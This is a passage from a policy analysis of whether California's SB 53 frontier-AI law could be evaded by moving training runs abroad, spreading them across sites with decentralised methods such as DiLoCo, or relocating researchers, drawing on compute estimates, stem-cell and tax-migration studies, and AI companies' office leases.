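California could add that duty without any power over chips or datacenters, because the developer is in San Francisco and knows what it is training. Checking the developer's report would be harder, because the billing records that could expose a false one belong to companies such as Oracle, and the machines are in states that haven't asked what they are used for.

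## Can a training run be moved abroad or spread over many sites?

A developer could easily move a training run abroad if the run barely passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Such a run would need about 30,000 older chips for three months, and a company can rent that many. A run that filled one of the largest American datacenters would be much harder to move, because a comparable site abroad would probably take a year or two to build and cost tens of billions of dollars. SB 53 would still cover the developer either way, since its coverage depends on who trained the model.

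### Renting, building and shipping

The quickest way to move a training run abroad is to rent machines there. Engineers in San Francisco can control chips in another country over the internet, so they only have to send the code and the training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes, which a 5-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in a little over a day.

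Finding enough free chips is likely to take longer, because owners of large clusters have little reason to leave them idle and may even let a competitor use them. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a datacenter in Memphis that had the computing power of 200,000 H100s by February 2025.

Building a large site is slow and expensive. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an Epoch AI estimate of $35 billion for New Carlisle, the Indiana site Amazon built for Anthropic. Quartz (2026) puts OpenAI's Stargate programme at about seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion, or roughly $57 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic would take about ten months to earn that much at its third-quarter revenue rate.

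The sites now under construction are larger still. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. The five largest planned sites on Epoch's list are all in the United States, although Epoch may have missed some abroad and counts a planned site only once construction has started.

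The fastest large project abroad may be the one in Abu Dhabi. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes an executive at Khazna, the company building it, as saying that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about 12 months of the announcement. He said he had never seen a project of that size move so fast in nearly 30 years in the industry. He was selling space in the campus, but even by his account the first customer would arrive more than a year after the announcement.

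Shipping chips out of a working datacenter makes little sense. If chips account for $20 billion of Stargate Abilene's $31.2 billion cost and lose their value evenly over five years, three months in transit would waste $1 billion. The developer would still need a finished building with power and cooling at the destination. Abilene's chips also belong to Oracle, and US export controls could block the shipment. It would be simpler to leave the old chips in Texas and send new ones from the factory to the foreign site.

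### A run at the legal threshold

An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job gets useful work out of about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours;
- 69 million ÷ 30,000 chips = about 2,300 hours, or 96 days.

With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the same chips would need about 48 days.

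Each H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 30,000 of them need roughly 40 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Stargate Abilene uses about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, which would bring the total down to 24 megawatts.

Rental prices vary a lot, but at $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, the run would cost between $140 million and $210 million. That is less than two days of Anthropic's spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Experiments would cost extra, possibly more than the run itself.

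The next table compares this with a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, the scale a one-gigawatt site could handle, according to Epoch AI.

| Machines | Computing power in H100s | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 3 × 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cluster | 30,000 | 96 days | 7.9 years |
| Largest site in August 2024 (Google, Nebraska) | 80,000 | 36 days | 3 years |
| First 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, if it matches Abilene's efficiency | 247,000 | 12 days | 1 year |
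| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 3 days | 85 days |

The threshold looks low because datacenters have grown so quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the rented cluster is 3% the size of Abilene. Many countries could supply 40 megawatts to a company that wanted to train there. But a developer would need nearly eight years to complete one of the largest runs on 30,000 chips, and the model would be obsolete by then.

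Abu Dhabi's first 200 megawatts, which Khazna expected to hand over in 2026, would be enough to complete a training run at the threshold in under two weeks, but a developer relying on them couldn't keep up with one that had the whole Abilene site.

### Why developers put machines abroad

The Gulf offers electricity and money. Zanon treats electricity as the UAE's main advantage in AI, and the regional funds Lee describes could provide OpenAI with money as well as machines. Diplomacy also matters, because the Abu Dhabi project is officially the UAE-US AI Campus and American chips can go there only with the US government's permission.

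OpenAI's other foreign plans have ordinary commercial explanations. In July 2025 it announced a site near Narvik, in northern Norway, citing cheap hydropower and a cool climate. India has one of its largest groups of users, and local machines also let it keep their data in the country.

The timing makes SB 53 an unlikely motive. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 and the Norwegian site two months later, when SB 53 was still a bill and Newsom had already vetoed the stricter SB 1047. OpenAI might have been preparing for tougher laws, but power, money and diplomacy are enough to explain these projects.

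The Gulf has also proved a risky place to put a datacenter. Amazon said drone attacks had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE, damaging the buildings and disrupting their power. Khazna's own datacenters kept running, and Khaleej Times reported in August 2026 that the new campus was on schedule. A month later, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran had named the campus as a target. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million gives a developer very little reason to move training from Texas to a place with these risks.

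A developer that wanted to escape American rules by moving to Abu Dhabi would need the American government's help to get its chips there.

Chinese companies are a much better example of regulation driving training abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. This was a fairly small operation. If each server held eight H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would have taken more than three years. But it shows that a company has to carry very little abroad if it can rent servers there.

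Obeying the export controls meant doing without the best chips, but that company could get around the controls for the price of rent and a few plane tickets. The controls depended on where the chips went, and the company could use the chips without bringing them to China, as the sceptical argument predicts. The US rule of November 2026 on remote rentals closes part of this gap because it depends on where the customer is based, which doesn't change when the customer switches datacenters.

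### How one run can use several sites

A developer that can't find one large site abroad might use several smaller ones. Decentralised training means training one model on machines at distant sites joined by ordinary networks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two versions, one in which a large company links its own datacenters and one in which volunteers pool their machines over the internet.

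Both have to overcome the slow connections between sites. In ordinary training, the chips process a batch of data, work out a small change to the weights, share it with every other chip and start on the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the chips repeat this cycle several times a second. Very fast cables make this possible inside a datacenter.

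Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters (weights), would take 5,000 years over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training would need around 235,000 updates, and each would take about eight days.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, avoids most of this delay by having the sites communicate much less often:

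1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps H.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which shows how its training has changed the model.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and begins again.

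In symbols, if M sites start from weights θ and site m ends with weights θ_m, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

Subtracting Δ from θ would average the sites' models. DiLoCo gets much better results by adding momentum, so each update also moves partly in the direction of earlier ones.

In DiLoCo, sites that train for H steps between exchanges send H times less data than in ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo could use 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. But the sites still sent the whole model at once, and fast sites had to wait for slow ones. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times while training continues.

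In the newest version, sites no longer have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If one group fails, the others carry on, and the failed group can catch up later.

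*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Conventional synchronisation would have taken more than 20 times as long. In a simulation with eight datacenters, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In Google's real experiments, the method achieved a benchmark score of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

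Even without regulation, large developers have a reason to use the method, because it reduces the time lost to chip failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed roughly every 26 seconds. A conventional run that could drop failed chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for a run split into eight independent groups.

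These models are still small. Google's largest was less than a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek V3, and Google compared its method directly with conventional training only up to 9 billion parameters. NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two datacenters about 1,000 kilometres apart and got over 96% of the speed of a single site. However, that test used only about 3,000 chips, and NVIDIA was promoting its own software.

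Spreading a run over many sites also doesn't reduce the number of chips or the power it needs, and may increase both. Epoch AI cites earlier research in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute, though Google's newer results suggest a smaller loss. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will first expand single sites to several gigawatts. That seems right while land and power are still available in places like Indiana and Texas.

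If developers do adopt the method, the sites could be in different countries. The UAE's smaller, hardened sites could train a model jointly with a datacenter in Texas, as long as each site had enough chips to hold and train its own copy.

### Training over the public internet

Volunteers and small companies have also trained models over the internet, but at a far smaller scale. The table includes the best-known runs. The last two compute figures use the usual rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The test scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

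| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^26 | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/350 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 | 67.1% |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the first two models weren't much use on it.

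The company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100 chips at 14 locations. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. Its next model, INTELLECT-2, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. This is easier to spread out because distant machines can generate the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines took part. For the larger INTELLECT-3, however, Prime Intellect used a single cluster. The company sells decentralised training, so its choice of a central cluster for its biggest project probably means the method still has drawbacks.

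Covenant-72B shows how much the software has improved. Participants sent only the most important changes to the model, at low precision, which cut the data they had to send by a factor of more than 146. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed 70 seconds to exchange updates, even though the model was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join, but these are expensive datacenter chips, so few people could have joined from home. At least 70 participants took part, with a maximum of 20 contributing at once.

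The finished model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, scoring slightly better on MMLU and worse on several tests of common sense. That is impressive for strangers who exchanged updates over ordinary internet connections, but the leading laboratories passed that level years ago.

Covenant's claim to be the largest run of its kind is open to question, because 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over 1-gigabit-per-second connections. The source is a company press release, which also said that 0G Labs had begun retraining the model and would publish the weights when it finished. Parameter count is also a poor measure of a run's size, because a large model trained on little data takes little compute.

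Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes a run in June in which the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed chips, including gaming hardware. *SPICE* (2026), a French and Canadian project, found that when connections are slow, participants do better to exchange fewer weights with more partners.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than was used to train the largest models. The biggest active network it found could do about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, and would have needed three and a half years to reach California's threshold. These estimates don't support the claim, made in a Fair Observer opinion piece, that every major objection to decentralised training, including scale, has been overcome.

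Epoch also found that the scale of internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts they will hold that long. It is less concerned about bandwidth than about the difficulty of gathering enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed only 2 × 10^25 operations in a 100-day run. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would have been enough for a frontier run if spent on AI chips instead, but Bitcoin pays people to take part.

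The compute used in the largest internet training runs may already be growing more slowly. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier, which is roughly fivefold growth per year, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend. Starting from Covenant-72B's size, internet runs would pass 10^26 operations around the end of 2027 if compute grew 20-fold a year, or in the middle of 2029 if it grew fivefold.

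California would find such a run hard to regulate. The organiser would be a frontier developer under SB 53 even if strangers supplied all the chips, but it would probably earn too little to face fines and might have no staff in the state. The participants could be anywhere, and the state might not know who they were.

### What moving the chips changes

Compute can move, as sceptics argue, at least for a run near the threshold. But SB 53 applies to whoever trained the model, wherever the chips are, which sceptics tend to overlook. OpenAI would keep all its duties under the act if it trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, or split the run between Abu Dhabi, Norway and Texas.

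The developer does escape the host state's control over permits and grid connections, which ends at the state's border. A run spread over several sites would also be hard for any one host to stop. If a government cut the power to one of eight sites running Decoupled DiLoCo, the other seven would keep training.

Moving the compute also makes it harder for California to check what a developer reports. The whole 30,000-chip run would need about 40 megawatts, which is below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking American datacenters. If the run were split over ten sites, each would need about four megawatts, and each owner's rental records would show only a tenth of the run. A regulator would have to collect records from all ten, possibly under ten different legal systems, to find out that the total had passed 10^26 operations.

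Network traffic would also be a less useful clue, because a site using DiLoCo keeps exchanging data with the outside, as a site serving chatbot customers does. The developer would probably have the most complete records of the run, and California could demand them in San Francisco for as long as the people managing the run worked there.

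## Would the researchers move?

Few researchers would leave California over a law like SB 53, which doesn't reduce their pay or forbid any of their work. Studies of scientists and inventors suggest that skilled people move in response to policy, though usually slowly and in small numbers. They respond more when a policy affects their own income or research, so a law that stopped certain experiments would probably drive more of them away.

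### Where they work now

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but both have offices in London, Zurich and Tokyo, among other cities. Some foreign offices mainly handle sales, while others opened because good researchers already lived nearby. OpenAI opened in Zurich in late 2024 by hiring three researchers who worked there for Google DeepMind.

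Moving a project costs much less if the company already has an office in the new location, because it has managers, a lease and a payroll there, and part of the team may not have to move. Under the assumptions in the worked example for Anthropic, all of its roughly 5,300 employees were in California and moving or replacing each one would cost $1 million. At that rate, moving a project of 200 people would cost $200 million. If 80 of them already worked in London, the cost would fall to $120 million, or $24 million a year over five years.

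The move would help the company escape a law only if that law depended on where people work, and SB 53 is not such a law. But if the London office belonged to a foreign subsidiary and its researchers had designed the training run themselves, the Californian parent could argue more credibly that it hadn't trained the model.

### Why researchers cluster

Researchers tend to work near others in their field, even in expensive cities. Moretti (2021) found in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* that the ten largest clusters in each field held 69% of US inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors.

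Moretti followed 109,846 inventors and found that when they moved to a city with a large cluster of inventors in their field, the number and quality of their patents rose considerably. Following the same people helps answer the objection that big clusters just attract better inventors, though it helps less if people move because a promising project is waiting for them. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, much of which companies keep secret, but the basic finding probably carries over. A laboratory that left San Francisco could take its own staff, but it would leave behind the people at other companies whom its staff learn from and whom it might later hire.

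California law makes it easy to change employers without moving. The state's courts have long refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor after leaving. This helps ideas spread between companies, but it also makes leaving California risky for an employer. If Anthropic announced a move to Texas, a researcher who wanted to stay in San Francisco could join OpenAI.

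Visas also keep some foreign researchers in place. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, needs a new petition to change employers and may find it hard to return after moving abroad. But when the US government refuses someone a visa, a company with a London office can employ them there. Strict immigration rules can therefore lead companies to expand the foreign offices that make a later move easier. These rules are federal, so California can't change them to keep its researchers.

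According to FREE Policy Briefs, a series of research summaries, colleagues' quality affects whether elite American life scientists move. These scientists are also less likely to move while their children are aged 14 to 17. AI researchers are probably younger on average, so fewer of them will have teenagers.

### How far taxes move people

Taxes give a rough idea of how much money it takes to make skilled people move. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) used patents filed from 1976 to 2010 to track star scientists' moves between US states. They found a long-run elasticity of 1.8 for personal income tax. If a tax cut raised scientists' after-tax income by 5% relative to another state, a state that used to attract 100 stars a year from the other would eventually attract about 109. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported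 that the effect was small in the short run.

Corporate taxes mattered about as much, with an elasticity of 1.9. But Moretti and Wilson found no such effect in states that tax companies only or mainly according to where they make their sales. In those states, a company's tax bill hardly changes when it moves its scientists. A safety law triggered by sales should work the same way, since a developer can't escape it by moving researchers to Nevada.

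Taxes affect top inventors' choice of country much more if they already live abroad. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used American and European patent records going back to 1977 to study the top 1% of inventors. The elasticity of the number living in a country with respect to the share of each extra dollar they keep after tax was about 0.03 for inventors in their home country and about 1 for foreigners. If a country raised its top tax rate from 40% to 46%, these inventors would keep 54% of each extra dollar instead of 60%, which is a tenth less. The country would then lose about 0.3% of its domestic top inventors and 10% of its foreign ones.

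Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors at multinational companies were more likely to take advantage of tax differences, while those whose company did more of its research in a country were less sensitive to taxes there. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in several countries but are based mainly in San Francisco, so the first finding suggests their researchers would be more likely to move and the second suggests they would be less likely to.

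Safety rules should have a much weaker effect than taxes because the company, not its employees, bears the cost. At the assumed $10 million a year, SB 53 costs Anthropic about $1,900 per employee. A single researcher with $1 million of taxable income pays California roughly $100,000 a year in income tax and would pay nothing in Texas. Those who stay in California are evidently willing to give up that much to be there. Some researchers also want safety rules, while hardly anyone wants to pay more tax.

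A costly law changes the comparison. The one-month annual halt in the worked example would cost Anthropic $1 billion, or about $189,000 per employee. That is enough for the company to offer its staff large sums to move, although staying was still slightly cheaper.

### The stem-cell case

Rules on research itself may affect scientists more than taxes do. The closest precedent is American research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into many other kinds of cell. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, which usually meant destroying an embryo. In August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding for this research to existing cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves).

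Scientists could still use newer lines with private or state money, but those who also held federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in physically separate laboratories. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, notes that Bush had expected more than 60 lines to qualify, but only 21 had approval five years later. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist, left San Francisco for Britain at about the time Bush announced the policy, though he had already decided to go and gave political uncertainty as a key reason.

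Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They counted later papers that cited 16 important stem-cell papers, separating those by American authors from the rest. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also made that breakthrough in 1998, the policy didn't affect it, and laboratories rarely worked on both. The comparison therefore gave a reasonable idea of how American stem-cell research would have developed without the policy.

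They found that American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 they could no longer detect it. Researchers at the top 25 universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Papers written with foreign partners dropped in 2001 but showed no effect after that.

Elite universities could find other money. Harvard's stem-cell institute, set up in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues caution that uncertainty about the policy, rather than the policy itself, may have caused some of the damage.

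In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found no significant loss overall. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and compared each country's share of them with its share of papers in related fields. "Flexible" countries allowed the research fairly freely, while "constrained" ones typically banned it but allowed work on other stem cells.

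| Authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both show a slow start in the United States followed by a recovery. Scientists published only 42 papers in roughly the field's first five years, so even a steep early fall has little effect on a total that runs to 2010. The other stem-cell papers are also an imperfect comparison, because scientists who lost funding for embryonic cells could switch to adult or animal ones.

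The table also suggests that a ban has a far larger effect than a limit on funding. Constrained countries produced more than a quarter of the papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Attitudes may explain part of the difference, since fewer scientists may want to do the work in countries where the public supports a ban.

SB 53 isn't much like either policy. AI companies have private money, so they don't need federal grants, and the law doesn't stop them from running any experiment. The cap on recursive self-improvement that California's expert panel proposed in November 2026 would be much closer to a ban. If officials imposed it, companies would have good reason to do that research elsewhere, and their researchers might want to follow the work.

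### Who moved, and what California's money did

In Levine's 2005 survey of stem-cell scientists, 34% of those running laboratories said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. Stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive rules rated their likelihood of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after Levine adjusted for age, tenure and other differences.

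An intention to leave is weaker evidence than a move, and only 35% of the scientists Levine contacted gave usable answers. Junior scientists in the field were no more likely than others to intend to leave, but 21% of them named another country as their preferred destination, compared with 7% in other fields. Levine thinks this is because more of them came from abroad. That explanation fits the finding that foreign inventors respond more to taxes.

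Few stem-cell scientists seem to have gone abroad because of the policy. The addresses on their papers show no lasting rise in departures. Papers written with foreign partners suggest that some found it easier to collaborate with a laboratory in a permissive country than to move to one. An AI company could similarly give a restricted part of a project to its London office and keep everyone else in San Francisco.

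California benefited from the federal limits. In November 2004, its voters approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Nearly 34% of the job offers that stem-cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11% in other biomedical fields, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), a blog post quoting another article by Levine.

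Lawsuits held up the money, so the state didn't make its first grants until April 2006, after the survey. Employers were therefore recruiting before the state had paid for any research. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (Levine 2012) found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem-cell scientists wanted to work, at least in the field's early years. Addresses on scientific papers suggest that moves to California rose for a while after the vote.

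Vakili and colleagues found that research became more concentrated in states that paid for it. After about 2007, the number of papers rose sharply in states that had started funding early and fell in those that offered no funding. California accounted for 30% of American papers in the field, but it already had strong universities, so funding alone doesn't explain its share.

Even so, when Levine asked laboratory heads which of eight factors would matter most in a move, 37% picked the strength of the network of collaborators and only 15% picked state funding. To attract AI researchers from California, a government would probably have to recruit several groups at once, so that each had others to work with. Gulf funds might be able to afford that.

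### If AI does more of the research

These studies all concern research done by people, but AI systems now do part of the work at AI companies. Anthropic puts Claude's share of its code in September 2026 at more than 90%, but that is the company's own count, and a company selling stock has a reason to impress investors.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the research it does, because it doesn't show who chose the experiments or noticed that a result was wrong. Anthropic still had about 5,300 employees when Claude was writing nearly all of the company's code.

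If a laboratory eventually needed far fewer people, though, moving would become much cheaper. The table again assumes that moving costs $1 million per person, spread over five years, and that the company could escape the law by moving its staff. The last column uses the costs from the worked example.

| People who have to move | Up-front cost | Yearly cost | Cheapest law worth escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
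| 5,300 | $5.3 billion | $1.1 billion | A two-month halt each year |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $200 million | A one-month halt each year |
| 500 | $500 million | $100 million | An annual audit, which would cost about the same |
| 50 | $50 million | $10 million | Disclosure, which would cost about the same |

A company with 500 essential staff might seriously consider moving to avoid an audit. The last few hundred people would be the hardest to replace and could demand a lot of money to move. This would probably push the cost per person above $1 million, and some people would still refuse to go.

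Automation might also weaken the reasons for clustering. If a company's researchers get most of their new ideas from its own AI systems, they have less to gain from living near people at other laboratories. The inventors Moretti studied had no such systems, so his results don't show how large this effect would be.

If laboratories automated most of their research, the work would depend more on compute, over which the federal government and the states that host the data centers have far more power than California. California's control would weaken because it rests largely on people the state can question, protect or take to court. SB 53's whistleblower rules, for example, depend on employees who manage risk and are willing to report what they see, and a largely automated laboratory might employ very few of them.

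## Have companies left places that regulated them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all expanded in California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, although OpenAI had warned that an earlier bill would drive talent out of the state. In other industries, strict rules have pushed some business elsewhere, mostly when compliance was expensive and the business was easy to move. Complying with SB 53 costs so little that the law was unlikely to make companies leave, so the lack of departures so far is weak evidence about what a stricter law would do.

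### What AI companies said about leaving

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed. OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities elsewhere, but didn't say that OpenAI itself would leave. It also endorsed a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Californian member of Congress, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. The bill would have covered OpenAI even though it was already a Delaware company, so incorporating elsewhere would have been pointless for it.

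Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to companies that served Californians from another state (Fortune, 2024). He also complained that OpenAI's letter didn't criticise a single provision (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). That was nearly true, since OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead.

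His reply works well against a company that wants Californian customers, but less well against the worry about entrepreneurs, who may have several reasons to start a company in Austin and could treat a new law as one more. But SB 1047 would have affected very few of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, plus expensive modifications of such models. Anthropic, which the bill would also have covered, told Newsom that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. It is unlikely to have said so if it had expected to have to move. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the predictions were never tested.

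A year later, OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure, and California's attorney general could have objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* relays the Journal's report that the company's leaders had talked about leaving if the state obstructed the change. The Journal cited unnamed sources and called a move a "last-ditch" option, SFist (2025) noted. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). The report and the denial could both be true, because executives can discuss an option without planning to use it.

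About $19 billion of OpenAI's funding depended on the restructuring, far more than the $10 million a year that the worked example for Anthropic assumed SB 53 would cost. But moving might not have helped OpenAI, because California's charity law could still have applied and Delaware's attorney general was also reviewing the plan.

Seven weeks after the Journal's report, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California. Outsiders can't tell whether the talk of leaving helped OpenAI get that agreement, but the headquarters clause suggests that the state took the possibility of a move seriously.

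### What they did after SB 53 took effect

At the end of January 2026, Anthropic leased an entire office tower at 300 Howard Street in San Francisco for 13 years, according to SFist's *Anthropic Signs Lease For Entire 27-Story Downtown Tower* (2026). The owners, DivcoWest and Blackstone Real Estate, put its size at 466,000 square feet. Newsom had signed SB 53 four months earlier, so Anthropic knew about the law when it signed the lease. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said that she and her brother Dario grew up in the city and founded the company there. Most new tenants praise their city, so the length of the lease is better evidence that Anthropic plans to stay, though it could sublet the tower if it changed its mind.

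Commercial Observer's *AI Giant Anthropic Near Deal to Lease All of 330 Hudson Street* (2026) describes 330 Hudson Street as Anthropic's future headquarters and says the company leased another 118,000 square feet nearby at about the same time. In October, Sing Tao Daily's *Anthropic傳擴大發展 租用米慎區工業建築* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering another 100,000 square feet in San Francisco for a research laboratory.

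Anthropic has added almost as much space outside California:

- **New York:** In July it finalised a lease on 466,000 square feet in Manhattan, where it previously had about 15,000, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026).
- **Seattle:** It confirmed a lease on 113,000 square feet, The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic expands in Seattle, signs South Lake Union lease* reports. KIRO 7's *Anthropic, the company behind AI-chatbot Claude, eyeing expansion* gives local tech talent as the reason.
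- **Cambridge, Massachusetts:** It announced an expansion there in September, according to Petersen (2026), in *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies*.

The signed leases with published sizes total about 584,000 square feet in California and 579,000 elsewhere. Four-fifths of the space outside California is in New York, which has its own frontier AI law. A company trying to avoid such laws would have chosen a different state.

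However, spreading out makes a later move cheaper. In January, 1,300 of Anthropic's 2,500 employees worked in the Bay Area, but the worked example assumed that its entire later staff of 5,300 was in California. If the share is still about half, moving would cost roughly $0.55 billion a year instead of $1.1 billion, and it would be worth moving to escape a law that halted training for one month each year.

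OpenAI has grown mostly within California. Its offices in San Francisco's Mission Bay district covered nearly 800,000 square feet in September 2025, according to Hoodline, and a million the following March, according to SFist's *OpenAI to Expand to East Bay* (2026). The company also leased 450,000 square feet in Mountain View and 202,000 in Richmond, across the bay, reportedly for robotics. In November, its hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive leased another 115,000 in downtown San Francisco, according to *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026). News of that lease came out the day after the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the venture had presumably negotiated it well before then.

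OpenAI's decision to stay is weaker evidence than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had promised to keep its headquarters in California. Its memorandum with the state's Attorney General also records that it would hire more people and expand its offices there. OpenAI's leases in the state may reflect both what it agreed to in order to get its restructuring approved and where it would have gone anyway.

OpenAI plans a London office for more than 500 staff, up from about 200, and praises the local talent, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. At about the same time, however, it paused Stargate UK, a datacenter project that would install 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 30,000 later, because of concerns about regulation and energy costs. This is a rare case of a frontier developer naming regulation as a reason to hold back. But energy costs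 alone might have been enough to cause the pause, and the regulatory concerns may have nothing to do with AI safety.

Smaller companies have behaved similarly. *AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab Takes 22K SF at 79 Fifth Avenue* (Davis, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company founded by a former OpenAI executive, leased its first New York office in August. AI companies accounted for more than half of the office space leased in San Francisco in 2026, according to World Journal's *OpenAI神祕團隊 租下金山萬坪辦公室*. The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) reports that total leasing in the first half of the year was near a 30-year high. Demand might have been even higher without SB 53, but any such effect must be small compared with the boom. Google and Meta's offices are harder to interpret because most of their staff work on other products.

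### Elon Musk's companies

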